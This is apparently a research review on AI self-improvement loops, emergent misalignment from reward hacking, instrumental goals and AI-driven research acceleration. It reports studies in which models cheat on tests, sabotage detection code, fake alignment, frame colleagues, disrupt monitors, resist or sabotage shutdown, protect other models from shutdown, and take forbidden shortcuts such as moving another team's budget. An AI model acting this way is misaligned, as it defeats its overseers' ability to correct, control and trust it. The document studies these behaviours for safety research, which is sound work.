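The agents are personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to her email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of the 48 sequences begins with five ordinary tasks, during which the agent receives feedback and can rewrite one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The experimenters then freeze the agent and give it five new tasks, all of which it can complete safely. The twin attempts the same five new tasks.

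An automated search rewrote each test task up to five times, looking for versions on which the evolved agent behaved unsafely and its twin did not. A language model also had to attribute the failure to one of the agent's earlier changes. The agents ran on three models, for a total of 720 tests. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the twins. The evolved agents failed on safety in 316 cases and the twins in none.

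The zero is not evidence that unchanged agents are safe, because the search was looking for tests that the twins passed. Das and colleagues also report the results for all the versions that the search tried, which are more informative:

| Result on 3,435 test versions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the evolved agent failed | 514 |
| Only the twin failed | 242 |
| Evolved agent's failure rate | 32.2% |
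| Twin's failure rate | 24.3% |

The second and third rows would be about equal if evolution made no difference and the search favoured neither agent, but the difference between them is too large to be luck. The 242 cases also show how often only one agent fails for reasons other than evolution, so a single pair of runs can't establish what caused a particular failure. The gap of 8 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the search kept steering towards tests that only the evolved agent failed.

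In one of these failures, an assistant running on Grok 4.3 had prepared insurance forms and then added a rule to its instructions that every administrative output must include the user's full insurance details. Later, the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner. The assistant sent the friend her insurance numbers, bank account number, balance and salary payment, while the twin met the safety criteria.

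However, the user had asked for "the comprehensive full-context picture", including insurance and banking details. Whether the assistant did wrong therefore depends on whether it should follow such an instruction or question it. The rule it had written for itself made it more likely to comply, but the test also pressured it to.

Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive data only when the caller asked, when it should have hidden the data by default. Such a fault is hard to spot in the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55%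 of those that followed changes to tools.

### Saving money on permission checks

Disputes about what counts as unsafe matter less when the rule is exact. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a program must never act without valid permission. A simulator records every action, so a program can't hide a violation. A program that refuses everything also fails, because it leaves permitted work undone.

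Each loop starts with a correct program, which Zhang and colleagues call the founder. In each generation, a language model (the editor) writes two new versions, with instructions to lower the program's running cost without breaking any of the permission rules. The loop normally keeps whichever version passes the tests with the lowest running cost.

A program can use fewer resources by storing the result of a permission check. In one of the experiments, a full check uses 12 units, an action uses 1, and asking whether a permission's version number has changed uses 1. A program that handles ten requests with a full check each time uses 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 units. A program that makes one full check, stores the result and asks about the version number for each request uses 12 + 10 × (1 + 1) = 32 units. The saving is legitimate as long as the version number changes whenever the permission does.

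The main experiment ran 288 sets of matched loops for 12 generations, with three language models as editors. In the standard loop, the gate used only half of the tests for the first three generations, so its score only partly measured safety, and it used all of them after that. Safety fell most in tasks where the program needs a simulated user's consent. By the third generation, running costs in these tasks had fallen by 70.6%, and only 15.3% of the programs were still safe. After nine more generations with the full tests, only 33.3% were safe.

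Selection for low cost was part of the reason. In the consent tasks, an unsafe program replaced a safe one 61 times, and the unsafe program was cheaper in 60 of these cases. But when Zhang and colleagues told the editors to make the code clearer and not to reduce its cost, 30 of 72 consent loops still ended with an unsafe program, compared with 48 under the instruction to save money. In a smaller follow-up, the weakest editor, Qwen3 Coder, produced unsafe programs in all six consent runs even when neither the instructions nor the selection favoured lower costs. This suggests that some editors also broke the rule by accident.

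### When permission can be revoked elsewhere

Full testing from the start prevents these failures, but only while the permission rules stay the same. In another experiment, the gate used every available test from the first generation. After four generations, the simulated service introduced delegated permissions, which depend on a grant held elsewhere. Revoking that grant cancels the permission but doesn't change its version number, so a program that relies on the version number keeps acting on a cancelled permission. The founder remains correct because it checks permissions in full every time.

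Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories with this change or a similar one. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. In the follow-up, where the rules never changed, GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only editor whose programs were always safe. Its skill at optimising within known rules did not protect its programs when the rules changed, and may have made them less safe if they relied more heavily on the version number.

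A loop that retested the incumbent under the new rules soon repaired it. But many systems choose from an archive of past versions, using the score each version received when it was new. Zhang and colleagues studied this using selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. In 22 of 48 histories, the old scores kept the same unsafe program in place for all 100 edits, although each of those archives also contained a correct program.

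In one of these histories, the loop kept choosing a program from the third edit because of its stored score of 0.108. That program would have scored zero under the new tests. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive, but the loop didn't use them.

Zhang and colleagues then copied the 48 histories as they stood after 20 edits. In one set they retested every archived program and updated its score, and in the other they kept the old scores. They ran both sets to 60 edits. The table also gives results on independent tests, which combine events in new ways and were not used in editing or selection.

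| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

In the history with the program from the third edit, the update replaced that program with the correct one from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new. On the original tests, relying on old scores left 22 programs unsafe, all in GPT-5.6 Sol's histories. In a separate experiment with Casbin, a real program for enforcing permissions, the unsafe programs were in Claude Sonnet 4.5's histories instead. There, relying on old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, and retesting reduced that number to zero.

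The three remaining failures show the limits of the tests. One program stored a separate permission decision for each request, but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the old decision about request B looked current and the program acted on it. The original tests never presented the requests in an order that exposed this mistake.

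Safety also depends on which program the loop retests. The loop chooses one program to run and one for the editor to revise, and the two can differ. When the loop retested only the program to be revised, it ran as many unsafe programs as it did with no retesting. Retesting the program to be run removed every failure on the original tests, even when the editor was revising an unsafe version.

### When every proposal fails

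Testing the incumbent again is not enough if the loop has no safe response to a failure. A common rule works like this:

```
test the incumbent and the two new proposals
if any of them passes:
    run the best one that passes
otherwise:
    run the incumbent
```

The loop reaches the last line only if the incumbent has failed along with every proposal. The line prevents the loop from adopting a bad proposal, but it also keeps an unsafe program running, even though the gate correctly rejected every candidate.

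In the follow-up, this rule accounted for all 346 generations in which an unsafe program ran after full testing had begun. These generations came from only nine starting programs, so they weren't independent. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A strong editor usually finds a repair quickly, but with a weak editor the unsafe program can keep running until the experiment ends.

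The loop can instead roll back to an earlier version, but this works only if that version passes the current tests. When the permission rules changed, Zhang and colleagues looked at each of the 72 histories and found the most recent program that had passed all the old tests. Twenty of these programs were unsafe under the new rules, and another 15 failed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues call it "validated rollback" when a procedure tests earlier versions again before choosing one.

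If no earlier version passes, the loop can pause. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a new rule that made every existing program invalid, including the founder. In 23 of 24 histories, the editor produced a correct program in the next generation. In the other, it took two generations, so the common rule ran an unsafe program for one generation, while a paused loop did no work during that time.

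Another remedy is to have the editor start from the founder instead of the failed incumbent. Zhang and colleagues tested both starting points on 42 failed programs from earlier loops, giving the editors the same information about the failures each time. After six generations, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the editors started from the failed code, compared with one when they started from the founder. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of the difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most one program was still unsafe from either starting point. The failed program keeps running until a new version passes, so editing the founder doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

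The main experiment compared several safeguards over the same 12 generations:

| Loop | Unsafe at the end, of 288 | Fully correct, of 288 | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Editing from the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Blocking forbidden actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

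The loops that ended with only correct programs still cut running costs by more than 43%, so safety did not require giving up all the gains. The 60.9% saving in the first row isn't a fair baseline for measuring how much was given up, because part of it came from leaving out necessary checks. Blocking forbidden actions stopped every violation, but it couldn't make a faulty program do the permitted work it had skipped.

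These savings don't count the resources used to run the tests. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next replaces it, testing uses more resources than it saves. If each version handles 100 batches, the total saving over the 12 generations is 35% with validated rollback and 37% with full tests from the start.

### Known rules and fixed editors

All of these safeguards depend on tests that detect the problem. In the experiments on delegated permissions, Zhang and colleagues introduced the new rule and its tests together. In practice, someone has to notice the change and write the tests, and until then nothing in the loop would trigger a rollback or pause. Moser and colleagues proved that automatic gates also have limits in principle, but here a missing test is enough to explain the failures. For privacy or honesty, developers may not have an exact rule to test.

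The editing models also stayed the same throughout. In a fully recursive loop, the improved agent would do the editing, and it might become better at finding repairs or better at writing code that passes incomplete tests. We can't learn which from loops with a fixed editor. These loops also leave the model's weights unchanged, and only Shao and colleagues tested changes to the weights.

The programs in these experiments were small components written for simulated services. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting, in which agents handle airline and retail customers in conversation, and the loop edits the agents' notes and sets how much of the conversation they see. In seven saved conversations, they had the customer withdraw permission and then tested what the agents did next. The agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 cases before the loop and 57 of 672 after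 six generations, so there was no sign that safety had got worse. But the loops had little opportunity to make the agents less safe, because they barely changed them. The loops aimed at efficiency had cut token use by only about 4.5%, and there was no clear change in how often the agents completed their tasks.

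## Experiments on whether narrow training changes behaviour outside the task

Zhang and colleagues' loops left the language model itself unchanged. When training changes a model's weights, a behaviour rewarded on one task might also appear in others.

Researchers have tested whether a model that learns to cheat on a task will go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. They have also tested whether a model trained hard to achieve goals will acquire instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because a model that habitually cheats may not have the goal of staying in operation.

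### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, training them further to imitate examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. But insecure code can harm whoever runs it, so the examples were arguably malicious already. Cheating on a test is a milder offence, and ordinary training can teach it by accident.

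*School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), by Taylor and colleagues, tested the milder case. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand short conversations in which an assistant reward hacks, many of them unrelated to computers. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the researchers filtered out any examples with harmful behaviour. They also trained comparison models on honest answers.

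The models trained to cheat also cheated on new tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating, such as trying to avoid being shut down. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that not every model showed this unrelated misbehaviour.

These models copied finished examples, whereas a model in a self-improvement loop would discover cheating by trial and error. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested a situation closer to that. They told a model about ways of cheating, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those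 ways of cheating worked.

The model learned to cheat and did worse on all the researchers' tests of wider misbehaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers gave it a coding task related to detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage it about 12% of the time. Training on the documents alone had not made the model more misaligned, so the change appeared during reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training afterwards restored good behaviour in chat, but problems remained when the model worked as an agent.

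### Cheating with permission

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggest that passing a programming test dishonestly can make a model help malicious users because the model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". For this to happen, the model has to treat cheating as bad and connect the act with its own character. A model trained on many stories about villains then has plenty of examples of how a bad character behaves.

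Developers can test this idea with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but it is now following instructions, so the cheating is weak evidence of its character. If the spread came simply from practising the behaviour, permission shouldn't matter. In Anthropic's experiment, a one-line change to the training prompt reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time it could.

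Inoculation also works for other unwanted traits. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) applied it to models trained on insecure code. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented nearly all the wider misalignment, while those that only mentioned being "evil" did somewhat less well.

A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, offers a way to choose the instruction's wording. Instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions before training, using much less compute than a training run. This can be difficult because an untrained model may refuse to follow them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of its prompts failed to bring out the bad behaviour,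 and that the model had to be asked to play a villainous adviser.

The success of inoculation doesn't prove that the model's idea of itself is the cause. The model may instead learn to misbehave only when its prompt looks like the training prompt. The behaviour would then disappear from ordinary tests but return whenever a prompt contained the right cue. Consistent with this explanation, telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" in the insecure-code experiment could still set off the wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that several common remedies can hide misalignment behind such triggers.

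More recent variants reduce the leakage without removing it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in a small set of clean examples that don't give permission to misbehave. This keeps more of the desired behaviour and makes accidental triggers rarer, but the model still misbehaves when someone explicitly asks it to. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the protection to an earlier stage of training and finds that ordinary inoculation prompting still works better.

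### Replications with open models

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because its models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a version with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on competitive programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. For comparison, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled.

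The models regularly learned to cheat, but the effects outside the task varied. This table shows some of the results with the most misalignment. The overall score averages several tests, including the two shown.

| Model | Source of knowledge about cheating | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
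| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |

One model framed a colleague 65% of the time, which is alarming, but it rarely misbehaved on the other tests. That doesn't look much like a generally bad character. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even with the cheats disabled, so cheating can't account for its whole misalignment score. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

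Inoculation gave unclear results. Golechha and colleagues trained a model with six prompts, and misalignment on the two tests in the table was highest with inoculation prompts, contrary to Anthropic's finding. But they used only one model and one run per prompt. Their training also included a KL penalty, which was associated with less spread of misalignment in other runs, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent.

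They suggest several reasons for the weak spread. With only three ways to cheat, a model can memorise them without learning anything more general. Many open models also have a weak sense of identity (some can't give their own name), so they may be less likely to draw conclusions about their character from the cheating.

Yudelson and Ivanov tested a setting with more kinds of cheating by training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks, without giving them documents about how to cheat. The models found ways to cheat on their own, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks as well. But their scores on Anthropic's tests of wider misalignment stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

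Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead. Yudelson and Ivanov think that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks and only a slight general inclination to cheat. If an obvious exploit failed on a new task, the models often gave up. The lack of documents about cheating may also matter, because such documents could teach a model to treat separate tricks as one trait, and perhaps to link that trait with malice.

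They then tried the reverse of inoculation. Partway through training, they added strict instructions never to cheat and called cheating a sign of "a broken, misaligned model". If models infer their character from what they do, cheating despite this warning should make them more broadly misaligned. Cheating dropped for a while and then recovered, but the researchers saw almost no change in wider misalignment. This is evidence against the proposed mechanism, but it is not very strong. The models had already learned to cheat when the warning appeared, and they trained with it for only about 50 steps. They never mentioned it in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

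*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later replication, supports Anthropic's findings more clearly. It used four or five training runs for each condition, and cheating increased misalignment on average. Both inoculation and training on tasks without exploitable flaws reduced it. The paper also tested whether changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents before training would protect it. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief, but its misalignment still rose when it learned to cheat. So a belief that a model states in its answers may not control how it generalises, while an instruction present when it cheats does.

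There is much more consistent evidence that models that learn to cheat in one way also cheat in others. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model could learn to cheat when only 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. But the effect depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

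A self-improvement loop with a flawed score is therefore likely to produce an agent that cheats on more tasks. In several experiments, models also went on to commit sabotage, but whether this happens depends on the model, how it learned about cheating and perhaps what it was told at the time.

### Training towards goals

None of this shows that training makes a model seek power or survival as a means to its goals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested for that more directly with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication and hiding unwanted actions. It reported more instrumental behaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve tasks than in models trained mainly on human preferences.

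The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differed in size, data and developer. Following one model through its training is a better approach. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) did this with InstrumentalEval and the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released copies from many stages. The developers trained the model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and code.

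| Training stage | Instrumental answers, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After training on examples | 19 |
| After training on preferences | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 100 | 28 |
| Step 200 | 35 |
| Step 800 | 17 |
| Step 1,375 | 13 |
| Final model | 9 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall, but most of the rise came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The further increase from 29 to 35 at step 200 could easily be noise, especially since that was the highest of many measurements. The fall to 9 is much clearer. So in this model, training on preferences raised the rate and training on tasks lowered it, the opposite of what the comparison by He and colleagues would suggest. A larger model from the same family also gave fewer instrumental answers at the end of reinforcement learning than before preference training (17 versus 27).

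The measurements have problems. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a second AI judge agreed with it only 55% of the time at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The experiment also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Models of this kind often write long reasoning before they answer, so if later versions wrote more, the cutoff may have hidden more of their behaviour from the judges. That could explain part of the fall even if the model's inclinations had not changed.

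A deeper problem is that the theory makes no strong prediction here. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for thousands of separate answers, and each task ended when the model answered. It therefore had little time to benefit from extra resources, like the ten-round agent in the earlier model of when improvement is worthwhile.

### Shutdown tests and clearer instructions

Written answers may also differ from actions. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even after the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the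 results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether o3 and similar models were defending themselves or were unsure which instruction took priority. The researchers built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

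| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after the task is complete | 100% |

The 7% overstates the resistance, because a model that paused to save its work also failed. Clearer instructions removed the behaviour even when the model faced replacement. The same wording produced no failures in 1,000 attempts, 500 each on o3 and o4-mini, so the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3% under those exact conditions.

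Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they didn't eliminate resistance. When DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own, so small differences in wording matter a great deal. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, which makes the results harder to interpret.

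Google DeepMind concludes that confusion about instructions explains the results better than a survival drive. A commenter on the post objected that instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival drive, because a model would protect itself if being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. On this view, the theory predicts the last row of the table, since a model that has finished its task has no reason to stay on. Someone replied that the models may have reasoned this way about the task in front of them, but that there was no evidence training had given them a general tendency to preserve themselves.

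Both are largely right, because they address different claims. In the tests, models did treat continued operation as a means to an end, but that end came from the prompt, and a better prompt could override it. The tests give little reason to think the models had acquired a lasting goal that would lead them to resist once the instructions were clear.

### Results on 2026 models

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test with these criticisms in mind. They gave ten models ordinary office-like computer tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall or preserving a long training run. In each, the agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or interfering with shutdown controls. Software checked what the agent had done. Each of the eight conditions had 210 runs.

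| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The shortcut was allowed in 18 of those 86 runs, so 5.1% isn't the rate of rule-breaking. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took it in 2% of runs.

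Agents were clearly influenced by whether the shortcut was useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed the shortcut in both cases, and the number of agents that took it fell from 17 to 1 when it no longer helped. This is better evidence of instrumental behaviour than the 2025 shutdown tests because usefulness changed while permission stayed the same. Telling agents that the stakes were higher had no effect, but making honest success impossible had a large effect. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first.

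Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took one in about 17% of runs. In one job with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and said the finance department would sort it out later. We can't tell from this which part of the models' training produced these differences.

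Clearer guidance helped here too. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, adding a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts under the blocked condition from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving the agent an approved way to report the problem worked equally well, perhaps because it then had an acceptable alternative to failing.

In another 2026 experiment, a team from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly interaction with the other model. In separate tests of self-preservation, Google DeepMind researchers had found that sabotage nearly disappeared when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. Dawn Song, one of the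 Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The theory of instrumental convergence wouldn't have predicted this result and can't easily explain it, because saving another model doesn't obviously help with the assigned task. Given the history of friendly interaction, the behaviour seems more like loyalty, or an imitation of loyalty learned from human writing. An agent that refuses to let other models be switched off is still a safety problem.

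### The missing experiment

The theory concerns an agent that keeps one goal across many situations. To test whether training produces the instrumental goals the theory predicts, researchers would train copies of a model towards one fixed goal for different lengths of time and measure whether the longer-trained copies tried harder to gain resources or avoid shutdown. No published study appears to have done this. The shutdown tests and *Instrumental Choices* put the goal in the prompt and compare finished models. Alparslan and colleagues vary the amount of training, but they train on many short tasks.

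Yudelson and Ivanov tested a model repeatedly over the course of its training, using a task it had never practised, in which it could speed up its work by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated steadily more as training went on. This result is suggestive, but the model mainly cheated by calculating answers in advance, and many of its training tasks had rewarded cheating. The rise could therefore be cheating that spread from those tasks rather than a growing interest in resources.

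A proper test would have to separate the two by using a goal that the model can achieve honestly, and would have to vary how long the model has to work towards it.

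## What has been observed inside AI developers

AI developers run more capable agents on longer tasks than outside researchers can. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their own research these agents do. The figures have no control group, because neither company has a separate research department working without AI for comparison.

Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how fast it is progressing. Fortune (2026) points out that it published its June 2026 figures while preparing to go public, when a company has reason to look fast. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. It plans to have strict security and monitoring in place by then, so it also has a reason to find that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

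### Counting code, tasks and agents

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code.

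If coding took up half the time on every project, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now produce much more code for each hour of other work, perhaps because they test ideas that weren't worth testing before. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, uses a model of this kind to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research speed, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

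One of Anthropic's measurements has a strictly fixed objective. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Because the task never changes, the models can be compared fairly, but Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and don't carry over to real training runs.

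Evidence about research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did next. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, it would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time.

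In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a constant bias in them could make the 26% too high but couldn't easily produce so large a rise.

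OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked, including time spent on failed work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

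OpenAI's success rates are more informative, though an AI classifier judged success and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. This fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for a research paper but not the thinking it needed to be accepted.

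### Has research itself sped up?

These counts don't measure the pace of progress. Anthropic tries to define it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

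In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent argument in Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, and that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

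Anthropic then invited METR to examine the question, which it did for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, with access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 employees. METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, although they give it access to their models. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

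The estimate depends heavily on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index and unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, when it included models from other developers | 1.4 |
| METR, lowest and highest across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
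| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The first and last rows come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the second from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the other two from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

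METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. AI alone would then not have doubled the pace, but the policy requires only that the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

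The choice of baseline could change that conclusion. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's is a period that METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. Suppose the index rose 12 points a year during METR's period and 15 a year during an earlier sustained burst. A present rate of 24 would then be double METR's baseline but only 1.6 times the policy's.

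Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the finding that matters most here.

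### A doubled pace and a compounding one

A self-improvement loop can double the pace of research once, or keep increasing it. A single year of data may not be enough to tell which is happening.

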